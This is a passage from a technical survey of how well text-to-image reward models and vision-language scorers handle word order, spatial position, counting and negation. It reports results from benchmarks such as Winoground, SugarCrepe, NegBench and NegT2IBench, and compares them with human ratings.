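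PickScore and HPSv2 show no sign that training on human preferences aligned the binding information in their text and image encoders. Both started from a CLIP ViT-H/14 model. Hsieh and colleagues tested a model of that design before any preference training, and it passed about 72% of the swap items. PickScore passed 65% and HPSv2 67%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two papers, but it suggests a small loss in accuracy.

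### What a score above chance can come from

The older scores reached only 54% to 57% on Winoground, and even that may overstate how much they respond to word order. In 26 of the 400 examples, the swap also changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Thrush and colleagues tested a small version of CLIP and counted an example as correct only if the model chose the right caption for both pictures, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. CLIP was correct on 21 of those 26 examples but on only 102 of the other 374, or 27%. Most of its lead over guessing therefore came from examples that hardly test composition.

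Failures on Winoground are ambiguous too. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites earlier judgements that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Thrush and colleagues' crowdworkers still got 89.5% of examples right by the same both-pictures rule, so the difficulty doesn't explain scores near chance. But a difference of a few points between two rewards could have little to do with binding or relations.

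The same model's scores in the counting columns differ by up to 25 points. CLIP passed 83% of CountBench but only 58% of CV-Bench's counting items. CountBench's images may partly explain the gap. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* notes that as the number rises, more of the images are simple flat collections of objects instead of real scenes. A reward could associate "nine" with neatly arranged objects and pass some items without counting.

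Choosing between two numbers is also much easier than naming the right one. In *CountCLIP* (2024), a small CLIP model named the right number for 27.5% of CountBench images, compared with 11% for guessing among nine numbers. That result is compatible with 82.6% in the two-way test. If the wrong caption contained a random one of the other eight numbers, a score of 82.6% would mean that the right number ranked between second and third out of nine on average. Such a rough sense of quantity might be enough to tell two spheres from nine, but is little use for telling two from three.

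### The loss from preference training

HPSv3 appears clearly better than the older rewards, but it trails the general VLM in the last row by 17 points on Winoground, 24 on swaps and 11 on WhatsUp. It beat the VLM only on CountBench, by about a point. It is even worse than CLIP at detecting an added object or attribute, at 80% against 90%. However, it predicts people's choices in the ImageReward test set much better, at 66.8% against 56.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

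The HPSv3 paper names a slightly different starting model, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison. Su and colleagues ran two strict ones, training two small VLMs, Qwen3-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, only on the choices behind ImageReward. The average below covers eight caption tests: Winoground, the three parts of SugarCrepe, WhatsUp, CountBench and the two parts of CV-Bench.

| Model | Average of eight tests | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp | Human choices predicted |
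|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B, before | 85.4 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-2B, after | 78.4 | 66.8 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 66.3 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, before | 76.1 | 69.7 | 83.3 | 76.4 | 55.7 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, after | 69.4 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 58.4 |

Both models lost about 7 points on average, with the largest drops on WhatsUp, of 18 and 17 points. SmolVLM2, meanwhile, improved by less than 3 points at predicting human choices. The losses were largest on position and word order, where the older rewards are also weakest, while both models' CountBench scores hardly changed. This is strong evidence that ordinary preference data can make a capable model's scores less compositional, although both models were small and the data came from a single collection of choices.

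Su and colleagues describe the loss as forgetting, but some of their other results suggest that part of it may come from how the score is read from the network. Before training, the score was the probability of "Yes". Afterwards it came from a new layer with random starting weights, which may fail to pick up distinctions that the network still represents. When Su and colleagues kept the "Yes" probability as the score and trained on the same human choices, the caption scores declined only mildly, although the model predicted human choices about 2 points less well. Training far fewer of the network's weights barely helped as long as the new layer was there. The scores were also lower early in training than later, as one would expect if the new layer was still undertrained, but not if training was slowly overwriting what the network had learned. The finished reward scores equally poorly under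 either explanation, but the two explanations point to different repairs.

Models that skip preference training avoid the problem. VQAScore, for example, beats HPSv3 on Winoground and on swaps, and roughly equals it on WhatsUp. Having a reward model reason at length does not necessarily fix the problem. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained on human ratings and choices that writes out its rating, passed 75.9% of Winoground, while a version that reasons step by step first passed 66.1%. However, the reasoning version was at a disadvantage because it had learned only to compare two pictures and was asked to rate one at a time.

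### Wrong captions that give themselves away

If the wrong caption in a test sounds odd, a model can reject it without using the image. Hsieh and colleagues found that earlier tests usually had this flaw. Rule-based programs had generated wrong captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate", along with gibberish. Hsieh and colleagues scored the captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. This scoring beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 test tasks.

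For SugarCrepe they asked ChatGPT for fluent and sensible wrong captions, and people removed the ones that happened to fit the picture after all. Hsieh and colleagues then balanced what was left. For each item they computed

$$g_k = M_k(\text{right caption}) - M_k(\text{wrong caption}),$$

where $M_1$ is the plausibility model and $M_2$ the grammar model. The pair $(g_1,g_2)$ places the item on a plane, which they divided into equal squares. If one square held 90 items and the square opposite it across the origin held 30, they kept 30 from each. After this step, for every item whose right caption sounds better there is another whose wrong caption sounds better by about as much, so neither blind model can beat 50%. Both in fact scored between 49% and 50% on every type of alteration.

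Training on captions with swapped words improved scores much less on SugarCrepe's swap items than on those made in the older way. On the older items, a CLIP model fine-tuned on photographs and their captions passed 69%, and adding captions with swapped words to the training raised that to 94%. On SugarCrepe's items, the same two models passed 71% and 76%. Most of the apparent progress came from learning to recognise machine-altered captions.

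The balancing may leave cues that those two models miss. People wrote the right captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a third blind model might find some difference in style. Winoground doesn't need such filtering, because each of its captions is right for one picture and wrong for the other. A model that always favours the same caption therefore gets exactly half of the items right. WhatsUp works in much the same way, because "under the table" is right for one photograph and wrong for another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B must therefore be using the pictures to score 83% and 97% on these two tests.

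This matters most for rewards built on language models, which give some sentences much higher probability than others whatever the picture shows. In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) scored captions by how likely LLaVA, an early open VLM, was to produce them for a given picture. When they replaced every picture with random noise, CLIP's accuracy fell almost to chance, while LLaVA's hardly fell on most of the older tests. This problem probably affects the likelihood of a whole caption more than the probability of "Yes", but a VLM's high score on an unbalanced test may still come from the wording of the captions rather than the pictures.

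### Harmless rewordings

Even in a balanced caption test, every altered caption is wrong, so a model can get full marks by marking down any caption that has been altered. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding hard positives, which are captions with a small change that doesn't affect the meaning. For example, a picture captioned "cutting board next to pan" comes with the wrong caption "cutting board far from pan" and the correct caption "cutting board near pan". For swaps, they changed the order in which a caption mentions two objects but kept each adjective with its noun.

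A model now passes only if it scores both correct captions higher than the wrong one. Guessing passes a third of the items, because each of the three captions is equally likely to score lowest. On replaced words, CLIP fell from 61.6% under the old rule to 46.8% under the new one, and on swaps it fell from 60.5% to 49.6%. Human annotators scored 97% and 100%.

Kamath and colleagues also measured brittleness, the share of items in which the wrong caption scores above one correct caption but below another with the same meaning. This happened in 23% of the replacement items for CLIP and 40% for DAC-LLM, a model fine-tuned on large numbers of wrong captions. DAC-LLM passed 87.6% of items under the old rule but 48.9% under the new one, barely more than plain CLIP. The small alterations in its training data always made a caption wrong, so detecting an alteration was enough to identify a wrong caption.

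CLIP scores correct captions only slightly higher than wrong ones. On the replacement items, its average score was 0.234 for the original caption, 0.226 for the wrong one and 0.229 for the harmless rewording. An error therefore lowered the score by 0.008 on average, while a synonym lowered it by 0.005. Accuracy doesn't reflect how small these differences are because it counts only which score is higher, but training on a reward depends on their size.

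Kamath and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, not preference rewards, so it is unknown how far ImageReward's 83.9% on swaps would drop. The consequences are milder for image generation than for captioning, because selection and training compare pictures under one wording of the prompt, so any penalty for the wording itself cancels out. The hard positives mainly undermine the claim that a model with a good caption score understands the sentence.

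### One prompt, two pictures

Preference training doesn't constrain the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so a reward could in principle respond to layout and still fail WhatsUp. A fair test of what these models learned has to keep the prompt the same and change the picture.

Winoground also allows this, since each example has two pictures, and general models did worse. The small CLIP model chose the right caption for both pictures in 30.75% of examples, but the right picture for both captions in only 10.5%. Guessing gives 25% either way. A model that scores one picture higher whatever the caption will get one choice right and one wrong, and so fail the example, which explains a score so far below chance. Thrush and colleagues saw this most clearly when both pictures came from the same photo series, where CLIP never chose correctly for both captions. The part of the score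 that came from the picture alone was larger than the part that depended on the caption.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built a test from generated images, using prompts much closer to what a demanding user might write. GPT-5 first wrote a prompt with several spatial relations. One prompt puts a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, with a pot lid, a spoon and a salt jar in stated places around them. GPT-5 then changed one to three of the relations, in this case by swapping the pan and the kettle, and kept the rest. The same image generator drew both versions, so that stylistic differences between generators couldn't decide the comparison. People discarded a pair if the first picture didn't match its own prompt or if the second had the same layout as the first. The test has 365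 pairs, and the task is always to pick the picture that fits the original prompt.

The preference rewards and VQAScore scored each picture separately. The general VLMs, listed from Qwen2.5-VL down in the table, were given both pictures together and picked the better one. Tang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a VLM may favour whichever picture comes first. HPSv2.1 is an update of HPSv2.

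| Model | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| HPSv2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| VQAScore | 56.7% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 58.3% | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
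| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |

With 365 pairs, a model that guesses would score within about 5 points of 50% nineteen times out of twenty. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 all score within that range. They therefore fail on position even in the format they were trained for, so the objection that caption tests are unfair to preference rewards doesn't explain this failure. Tang and colleagues' pairs don't test colour or number, so they don't contradict ImageReward's good result on swaps.

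The test doesn't remove the part of the score that depends only on the picture. Each pair appears under only one prompt, so one kitchen may score higher just because it is better lit. If such differences favour the right picture as often as the wrong one, they pull every accuracy towards 50%. A reward with 51% accuracy could therefore respond to layout, but too weakly to outweigh the usual differences in appearance. For selection and training, that is little better than not responding to layout at all.

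HPSv3 scored 5 points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B here, but 11 points below it on WhatsUp in Su and colleagues' caption tests. A 5-point difference on 365 pairs could be due to chance. The task also differed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to compare two pictures at once, which small models may do badly, instead of reporting a probability for each, while HPSv3 was trained to compare pictures. The prompts are also long, and a model that handles one relation may fail to keep track of six. Whichever explanation is right, the picture test doesn't reproduce the loss that the caption tests clearly show, and the evidence for that loss rests on Su and colleagues' two controlled runs.

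One check in those runs used generated pictures from MJ-Bench, which contains pairs of images for one prompt, with human labels for which one satisfies the prompt better. The version of Qwen3-2B trained only on human choices agreed with 62.4% of the labels overall, 66.1% on counting and 67.1% on spatial relations. Its 73.2% on WhatsUp had somewhat overstated its ability. The MJ-Bench scores are close to HPSv3's 65.2% on Tang and colleagues' pairs, but well below the 76.9% of human choices that, according to Ma and colleagues, HPSv3 predicts on its own test set.

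A reward that ranks pairs only moderately better than chance helps little when it has to pick one faithful picture from among many wrong ones. Suppose that best-of-16 selection includes one faithful picture and fifteen with a layout error, and that the scores of faithful and faulty pictures follow bell curves of equal width. A reward that ranks 65.2% of pairs correctly will then select the faithful picture about 15% of the time, against 6% for a random pick. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.1% accuracy, the figure is about 70%. These percentages are illustrative, since real scores won't follow this model exactly.

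The general VLMs' results show that the distinction is detectable, and that larger models in one family detect it better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their makers' best models, so scores above 95% are probably possible on this task. The evidence on later models comes from question answering, not reward scoring, and suggests that position is not a solved problem. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of 314 questions about "left of" and 83% of 327 about "right of", compared with 93% for "in front of". *SpatialChain* attributes the difference to shortcuts, since models can often guess which object is in front from what the objects are, but not which is on the left or right.

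Crowded pictures are even harder. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests models on scenes with many instances of many objects, where people score close to the maximum. On attribute binding, always giving the most common answer is right 34% of the time, and several models did no better. Two models reached 72% and 73% on synthetic scenes but only about 46% on real ones. The best counting score was 71.7, about 18 points below the human score. A picture of a market stall with seven red apples among green ones is therefore harder to judge against its prompt than a picture of two objects on a plain background.

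## Tests of negation

The tests above change a colour, a position or a number, all of which describe something that should be in the picture. Negation is a separate problem because the prompt names something that should be absent, as in the last condition of the cube prompt, "with no cone". A score that doesn't account for how words combine rates two colour-swapped pictures about equally, but it does worse on "no cone", where it rates the picture with the cone higher.

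The word "no" doesn't rescue a score that only adds up words. Let $v$ be a word's vector and $u$ what an object adds to the image embedding. Putting a cone into the picture changes the score by about

$$u_{\text{cone}}\cdot v_{\text{cone}}+u_{\text{cone}}\cdot v_{\text{no}}.$$

The cone lowers the picture's score only if the second term is negative and larger in size than the first. But "no" has only one vector. If it outweighs the name of whatever object appears, it also outweighs "cube", and adding the cube that the prompt asks for lowers the score too. The score can fall for the cone and rise for the cube only if it connects "no" with "cone".

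Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NEGT2IBENCH* that negation is also awkward to test. Cups rarely fly, so a generator can produce a correct picture for "a cup that is not flying" even if it ignores the "not". Given "a non-wooden bench", it can also avoid drawing a wooden bench by drawing no bench at all, even though the prompt requires one.

People mostly caption what they can see, so training captions offer little help with negation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, searched the 414 million captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train several versions of CLIP, and found negation in only 0.70% of them. Often the negation had nothing to do with the picture, as with a photograph of ribs whose caption included "You will NOT fail with this technique".

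### Choosing among four captions

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which has 79,000 test items. In its multiple-choice part, a model sees a picture and picks the one correct caption out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A caption may affirm something ("this image includes A"), deny something ("this image does not include B") or do both. The wrong captions affirm an absent object or deny a present one.

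The best result among the CLIP models was 39%, on photographs from COCO. Larger versions did no better, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, two newer image-and-text encoders. The version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped captions reached only 29%. ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, also did no better than the original.

The 39% is an average of very different results. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) splits CLIP's answers by the type of correct caption. CLIP was right 69.1% of the time when the correct caption only affirmed something, 6.8% when it only denied something, and 39.3% when it did both. The 6.8% is far below chance, so CLIP favored the wrong captions. In one of the paper's examples, the picture contains a tennis racket and no car. CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the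 correct caption, which denied the car. A score based on overlap between the caption's nouns and the picture's contents makes the same mistake.

Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on web images with new captions that mention absent objects, and added multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Accuracy on COCO rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, whereas fine-tuning on the original captions of the same web dataset lowered it to 34.7%. The shortage of negated captions therefore explains at least part of CLIP's difficulty with negation, although 54% is still low for questions with four options.

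### Negation inside CLIP

NegBench also tests retrieval, where the model searches thousands of photographs for one that matches a caption such as "the kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight". In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) object that retrieval scores can't show whether a model understands negation. The benchmark accepts only one photograph per caption, so a model gets no credit for returning any of the many other photographs of empty kitchens in COCO.

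A VLM judged the results instead, checking first whether the picture showed the right scene and, if so, whether it contained the forbidden object. CLIP's top result showed the right scene for 47.2% of captions and showed it without the forbidden object for 40.3%. So when the scene was right, the forbidden object was absent about 85% of the time. For the version of CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's training data, the figure was about 88%. Most failures therefore came from finding the wrong scene, and many of the successes probably needed no grasp of negation, because the forbidden object was unlikely to be there anyway. This is a good objection to the retrieval test, but it doesn't affect the multiple-choice test, where each item has one right answer.

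*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) located the parts of CLIP's text encoder that process negation. Following that work, Sammani and colleagues also looked for negation inside the encoder. They had a language model negate each of 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's internal states to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. By the fourth layer, its accuracy was at least 99%. That alone proves little, since a classifier could succeed by detecting words like "no" and "without" anywhere in the sentence.

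Their next step gives better evidence. The classifier's weights define a direction $d$ of length 1 in the encoder's internal space, and they pushed each layer's state $h$ along it:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, d,\qquad \alpha=0.13.$$

On 900 short queries with a negation, such as a supermarket scene with a cart but no cashier, the share of top results that passed both questions rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, so nearly half were still wrong. The version fine-tuned on NegBench's data reached 53.1%, and it came out slightly ahead with a different judge. So CLIP has a usable negation direction, and a small shift along it works about as well as fine-tuning on millions of examples. Koishigarina and colleagues found something similar for binding, where each encoder held information that the similarity score didn't use.

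Another repair avoids the word "no" altogether. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, add a small network that extracts the forbidden concept from the text and subtracts the picture's similarity to it from the usual score. Pokhrel and colleagues have CLIP look for the forbidden object as if the caption had asked for it, and then reverse the result. If $e$ is the evidence for a cone and $c$ is the level that separates "probably there" from "probably not", the score for "no cone" is

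$$R = 2c-e.$$

A picture with strong evidence for a cone ends up with a score as far below $c$ as the evidence was above it. The full method raised one version's accuracy on the COCO questions from 24.8% to 82.4% without changing CLIP's weights. That figure overstates how well the method would work as a reward, because the method also uses the objects named in the competing captions, and a reward for one prompt has no such list. Even so, CLIP can often detect whether the object is there, so much of its failure evidently lies in how it handles the sentence.

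### Reward models against human labels

Elfatairy and colleagues tested rewards directly on generated images. Their benchmark, NegT2IBench, has 4,800 prompts with affirmed or negated colours, materials and relations, such as "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is "not above" a parking meter. Every object in the prompt must still appear, so the benchmark doesn't cover prompts that exclude an object, such as "no cone".

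For 600 of the images, three people each answered a yes-or-no question about every object and every statement in the prompt. An image's human score is the share of these objects and statements that the majority found satisfied. Elfatairy and colleagues compared the human scores with each model's scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of image pairs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and negative when one ranking tends to reverse the other.

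| Scorer | All 600 images | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| NegationCLIP | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| HPSv2 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| PickScore | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| VQAScore | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, whole prompt | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
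| Qwen3-VL-32B, separate questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Detector rules | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One person against two others | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

PickScore's 0.277 over all the images is the best result for any similarity or preference score. However, this result is a weak measure of negation alone, because about half of the benchmark's statements are positive. It also depends on ranking images made for different prompts against each other, which puts preference rewards at a disadvantage because their training doesn't put different prompts on one scale. In pairwise ranking accuracy over the same mixture of prompts, PickScore reached 83% and the best judge 95%.

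The next two columns are more informative, although they share the problem with scales. PickScore reached 0.49 when the prompt made one positive statement but fell to about zero when it made one negated statement. CLIPScore fell in the same way, and BLIPScore, the same kind of similarity computed with BLIP, fell to −0.22. Each column rests on only 70 to 90 images, with an uncertainty of typically about 0.16 either way, so the estimates are too imprecise to identify the worst reward. HPSv2 scored 0.21 with one negated statement, but this apparent exception didn't recur with two. The evidence is that all six similarity and preference scores dropped, while the judges and the detector rules did not.

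If these scores respond to the forbidden word, $\tau$ may be near zero rather than strongly negative because the human score also depends on whether the objects are present. A reward that gives higher scores to pictures with a cup gets that part right, but it also gives higher scores to red cups, which is wrong, and the two effects may roughly cancel. For relations, there may be nothing to cancel, because the older rewards hardly respond to position.

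NegationCLIP shows that a gain on caption-style tests may do little to improve the scoring of generated images. Park and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 captions that contained negation and matched their images. On their own test, which involves choosing which of two image patches fits a phrase like "not riding an elephant", accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.1% (chance is 50%). When used to score generated images, NegationCLIP beat CLIPScore by only 0.035 overall.

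Elfatairy and colleagues did not test HPSv3 or any other preference reward built on a VLM. General VLMs handled a single negation fairly well. Preference training might preserve that ability or damage it, as it damaged the handling of word order and position in the two small models that Su and colleagues trained.

### Asking for the presence of the forbidden thing

The judges' results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Elfatairy and colleagues asked them about each prompt in three ways. The first was a single question about the whole prompt, including negated phrases such as "non-wooden bench", which is also how VQAScore works as a reward. The second was a list of separate questions in positive form, such as "is the bench wooden?", where the right answer is "no". The third was the same list with the negations kept, as in "is the bench non-wooden?", where the right answer is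 "yes".

They measured agreement with people's pass-or-fail verdicts by Cohen's $\kappa$, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance if the two raters passed images independently, each at their own observed rate. With positive questions, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with the human verdict on 531 of the 600 images, or 88.5%. People passed 34.3% of the images and the judge passed 33.5%, so they would agree on about 55.2% by chance. That gives $\kappa=(0.885-0.552)/(1-0.552)=0.74$.

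The correction for chance matters because most of the images were wrong. mPLUG, the small question-answering model that Hu and colleagues used in TIFA, failed nearly every image and so agreed with people on 69% of them, but its $\kappa$ was only 0.16.

| Judge | Whole prompt | Positive questions | Negated questions | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 46% |
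| VQAScore's model | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 78% |

All eight judges in the study did worse on the negated questions, by between 1.3 and 18.8 points, where a point is a hundredth of $\kappa$. The pictures were the same, so the loss comes from the wording. The last column shows how this happens. A bench is either wooden or it isn't, so a judge that understands both questions should always change its answer when the question is negated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 41% of the negated statements. Larger size doesn't reliably prevent the loss, as InternVL3.5-38B lost about 17 points.

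The figures for the whole table understate the effect, because most of the questions in each list contain no negation. On the negated statements alone, Qwen3-VL-32B's $\kappa$ fell from 0.61 with positive questions to 0.44 with negated ones, and InternVL3.5-38B's fell from 0.54 to 0.19. One person's agreement with two others on these statements was 0.60, so with positive questions the best judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

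The remedy is cheap. A question-based reward can ask whether the forbidden thing is present and give credit for "no":

$$r(x,c)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{required}}P(\text{"Yes"}\mid x,q_i)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}P(\text{"No"}\mid x,q_j)\Big].$$

For the cube prompt, that means asking "is there a cone?". When the prompt forbids a property, the reward must also check that the object exists, as DSG does. Handling negation still requires a language model to sort the prompt's conditions into required and forbidden, but it can do this once per prompt, without looking at an image. The same idea can cover exclusions that users don't state. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a generator with a score for requested content and a separate penalty for unwanted additions.

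The detector rules, which need no question, reached a $\kappa$ of 0.72, above every judge except Qwen3-VL-32B. This figure is slightly inflated, because Elfatairy and colleagues had set some of the thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images. The rules are also lenient with negated relations. If two objects are at nearly the same depth, neither counts as in front, so "not in front of" passes. More than half of the passes for negated depth relations were of this kind.

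### Forbidden things in generated pictures

Elfatairy and colleagues then used the rules to score 211,200 images from eleven generators. Nine of the eleven did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. FLUX.2-klein-9B dropped the most, from 72.8% to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B barely changed, at 55.2% and 54.8%. Of all failed statements, 41.5% were negated ones for which the image showed what the prompt had forbidden.

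Negation lowered success rates most for colour. Averaged over the generators, requests for a colour succeeded 85.0% of the time, and requests to avoid one succeeded only 31.3% of the time. A generator given only the words "a cup" would probably avoid red much more often than that, which suggests that naming a colour makes it more likely to appear. Elfatairy and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, so it is unclear how many of the successes happened by chance.

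*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures generated from pairs of prompts. One prompt forbids a concept, and the baseline prompt asks for it rather than leaving it unmentioned. For example, one prompt asks for a country road with an ambulance, and the other asks for the road with no ambulance. If the ambulance appears in both pictures, the generator has failed to suppress it. If it appears only when the prompt forbids it, the generator has inverted the request. Three models scored how clearly each picture showed the concept, in response to questions phrased without negation.

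Across about 456,000 pairs from three open generators, automatic labeling identified five inversions. It classed the concept as clearly present in both pictures in 13% to 17% of pairs, and as reduced but not gone in another 9% to 13%. Most of the remaining pairs got no useful label because the scores were too low even when the prompt had asked for the concept. People who checked 600 pairs from two of the generators saw the concept in both pictures in 59.8% of pairs, clean suppression in 6.2% and inversion in 0.5%. Their labels matched the automatic ones poorly, with a $\kappa$ of 0.09, so the human figures are the ones to rely on.

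The rarity of inversion is not very surprising. A generator that draws an ambulance when the prompt forbids one will nearly always draw one on request, and the automatic label required a very low score for the requested picture, which was rare. The high rate of failed suppression is more important, and it agrees with the 41.5% from NegT2IBench. Two of the three commercial generators did better than the open ones, but still not well. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 reduced the concept's score by an average of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.027 for the open generators, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image outperformed the open generators by a similar margin. Midjourney v7 did no better than the open generators.

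Neither study shows that rewards caused these failures, because both tested finished generators without comparing the same generator before and after training on a reward. Generators learn from captions before any reward training, and some encode the prompt with CLIP's text encoder, so they could easily fail at negation without it.

Evidence on the text encoder's role in this is mixed. When Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures that respected a negation rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. In NegT2IBench, the same kind of swap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Park and colleagues' larger gain is less certain because they used mPLUG, the weakest judge in the table above. The two versions in NegT2IBench ran with different settings, so that comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

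Comparing old and new generators doesn't show whether reward training made them worse at negation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predates ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, passed 44% of prompts with one negated statement, a higher rate than five of the nine newer generators. But it passed only 36% of prompts with one positive statement, and a generator that often fails to make a cup red on request will also often fail to make it red when the prompt forbids it, and so pass by accident. The reward results support a narrower conclusion, that training on a reward that ranks pictures for negated prompts no better than chance gives the generator no consistent push towards leaving the forbidden thing out.

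## Agreement with human ratings of generated images

Researchers can also check a reward by comparing its scores with people's judgements of generated images, as Elfatairy and colleagues did for negation. This doesn't require building minimal pairs, so the images contain whatever mistakes the generators actually make.

The usual measure is Spearman's $\rho$. It replaces every human rating and every score with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

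$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\;\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}},$$

where $R_i$ is the rank of picture $i$'s rating and $S_i$ the rank of its score. Like Kendall's $\tau$, it runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Only the order counts, so rewards with different scales can go into one table.

### Twelve scores in eight categories

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 pictures from the benchmark T2I-CompBench++, which sorts its prompts into eight categories. The table shows nine of the scores and six of the categories. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2. DA Score uses a question-answering model's answers about each object and its attributes. Aesthetic Score estimates how attractive a picture is without using the prompt.

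| Score | Colour | Texture | Position (2D) | Depth (3D) | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.535 | 0.369 | 0.315 | 0.223 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 0.263 | 0.516 | 0.299 | 0.139 | 0.337 | 0.167 |
| HPS | 0.219 | 0.601 | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.471 | 0.270 |
| ImageReward | 0.580 | 0.734 | 0.394 | 0.401 | 0.484 | 0.424 |
| DA Score | 0.772 | 0.711 | 0.318 | 0.297 | 0.462 | 0.488 |
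| TIFA | 0.684 | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.195 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| DSG | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.328 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.411 |
| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.339 | 0.473 | 0.638 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

No type of score agrees best with human ratings in every category. Question-based scores lead in five of these six columns, but ImageReward leads on texture and also on shape, and HPS leads on relations such as a man holding a guitar. On counting, ImageReward beats every question-based score except TIFA. Preference rewards also differ a lot from one another. On colour, PickScore does slightly worse than plain CLIPScore, while ImageReward does twice as well.

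If the 2,400 pictures are spread evenly, each category has 300, and each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.1. TIFA's lead over ImageReward on counting could therefore be chance, but DA Score's lead over PickScore on colour is too large to be chance. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally against judging scores on a single subset of data, such as one set of capabilities.

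Kasaei and colleagues also fitted a linear model for each category that predicts the ratings from all 12 scores. PickScore's weight was +2.5 for colour and −2.8 for depth, although on its own it correlates positively with the ratings in both. Sign changes like this are common when predictors are correlated, so the weights are weak evidence of which scores respond to composition.

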